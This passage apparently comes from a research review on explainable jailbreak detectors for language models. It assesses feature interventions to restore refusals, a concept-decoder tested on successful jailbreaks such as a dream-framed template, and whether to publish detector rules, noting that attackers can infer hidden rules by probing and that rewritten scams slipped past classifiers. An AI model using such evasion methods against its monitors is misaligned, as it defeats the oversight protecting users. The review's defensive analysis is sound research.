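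They then tried to restore the refusals by setting the three most strongly activated new features to zero for each successful attack. All four attempts failed, although they claim in the abstract that targeted interventions improve robustness. An intervention that worked half the time would still fail on all four about 6% of the time, so four failures don't show that the features were irrelevant. The zeroed features also made up only about 15% of the new activation. Still, an operator who treated them as the cause and switched them off would have prevented none of the attacks.

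When the researchers ran the analysis on 500 more pairs, in which the two prompts had unrelated subjects, rerouting was zero every time because the two graphs shared no paths to compare. To use this method on incoming prompts, an operator would first need to find a closely related harmless prompt for each one.

### Predicting behaviour from a few concepts

A good explanation should also let someone predict what the model will do. Huang and colleagues built this requirement into training. Their encoder reduces the model's activations at each token to 16 concepts. A second language model, the decoder, receives only these concepts and a question about the first model, such as what it is thinking about. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't tailor the concepts to a particular answer.

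The researchers tested the system on jailbreaks that had already obtained harmful help from Llama 3.1 8B. They applied three templates to 50 harmful actions and used a language model to judge whether the decoder's answers showed awareness of the action. On the template that presented the request as a dream, the decoder succeeded 50% of the time. Every other method, including asking Llama itself, succeeded less than 30% of the time.

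On another template, removing the 16-concept limit more than tripled the decoder's success rate. The activations contained the information, but the short list of readable concepts lost much of it. These figures may also be somewhat optimistic, since the researchers chose the question wording that worked best for each method and template. All the test prompts were successful jailbreaks, so the results don't include a false positive rate.

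Huang and colleagues also asked why Llama refuses harmful requests. Its refusals usually cite the user's safety. When they asked the decoder whether the model was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder's answer mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, the description of one of the most active concepts mentioned legal contexts and responsibility, which they regard as independent support.

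That support is weak because the concept was active in nearly every case, including many where the decoder did not mention liability. Its description also covers full stops and references to future events. The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to test directly why a model refused.

There is better evidence for the decoder's explanation of an arithmetic mistake. Llama often claims that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and the decoder sometimes attributed this error to concepts related to dates. Earlier research had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrected the error.

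### Whether explanations help reviewers

A search found no user studies that tested whether explanations from jailbreak detectors improve human review. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) notes that few studies relate explanation methods to false positives and false negatives in harmful content detection.

The closest study concerns cheating in a video game. *XGuardian* (2026) gave four former reviewers six cases to judge, including two honest players whom its detector had wrongly flagged. It tested whether the detector's explanations would lead reviewers to make more false accusations, and reports that the explanations did not mislead them. The reviewers decided correctly about one of the honest players. Six cases are too few to measure an effect on accuracy, and reviewing a recorded game is quite different from judging a prompt.

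Islam and Surdeanu report that people largely agreed with the highlighted words in LEG's training data. This shows the explanations look sensible to people, but a sensible-looking explanation could make a reviewer more likely to accept a wrong verdict. *RealGuard*, whose guard model can give human auditors short explanations, warns that these explanations may be misleading.

A useful experiment would randomly assign reviewers to see a verdict alone, with its real explanation, or with an explanation taken from another prompt. If the real explanations helped no more than the mismatched ones, reviewers would be responding to the presence of an explanation, not its content.

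### Whether to publish the rules

Attackers can learn from published rules what a detector checks for and what it misses. For example, anyone who reads GAVEL's nine rules can see that none covers chemical weapons.

Knowing a rule helps an attacker only if they can cause the harm without triggering the rule. Rozenfeld and colleagues expect this to be difficult, which is most plausible for harms that depend on the concept named in the rule, such as scams that rely on threats. Their expectation also assumes that the classifier recognises the concept whenever it is present.

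An attacker who can send prompts and see which ones the system blocks can gradually infer a detector's rules, even if the operator keeps them secret. Supporters of secrecy argue that having to guess the rules makes a detector harder to evade. Secrecy does slow the attacker down, and it gives the operator more blocked prompts from which to recognise an attack in progress. The adaptive tests of JBShield, RTV and Anthropic's classifiers don't measure how much protection secrecy adds, because they did not compare attackers who knew the rules with otherwise identical attackers who didn't.

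Rozenfeld and colleagues point to computer security, where defenders publicly share rules for tools such as Snort, which inspects network traffic, and YARA, which identifies malicious files. Sharing is worthwhile even though attackers can read the rules and change their software to avoid them, because many attackers reuse the same tools and one organisation's rule can protect many others. GAVEL could offer a similar benefit, since its rules and example texts work with any model.

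The analogy to YARA is weaker when it comes to how rules are applied. A typical YARA rule matches fixed sequences of text or bytes, so everyone who applies it to the same file gets the same result. GAVEL's operators each train a classifier on their own model's activations, so two operators with the same rule could reach different verdicts on the same conversation. An auditor who approved the rule would still have to test each classifier.

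To evade a fixed pattern, an attacker has to remove it from the text. A GAVEL rule can fail even if the threat is still in the text, when the classifier doesn't recognise the threat. This happened with some of the rewritten tax authority scams in GAVEL's tests, although the rewriting did not target the rules.

Such failures defeat a rule that requires the missed element, but not one that accepts alternatives. Attackers and defenders can both use a published formula to find rules that depend on a single element. Defenders could then add alternatives, though this would cause more false alarms.

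As a compromise, the operator could show the rules to auditors but not to users. The auditors would also need the trained classifiers, their thresholds and realistic test conversations, because the rules alone don't determine the verdicts. The employee whose fraud leaflet was blocked still couldn't point out the mistake without knowing which concepts the detector had found. The operator could disclose those concepts for each blocked request, although an attacker could collect enough of these explanations to reconstruct the rules.
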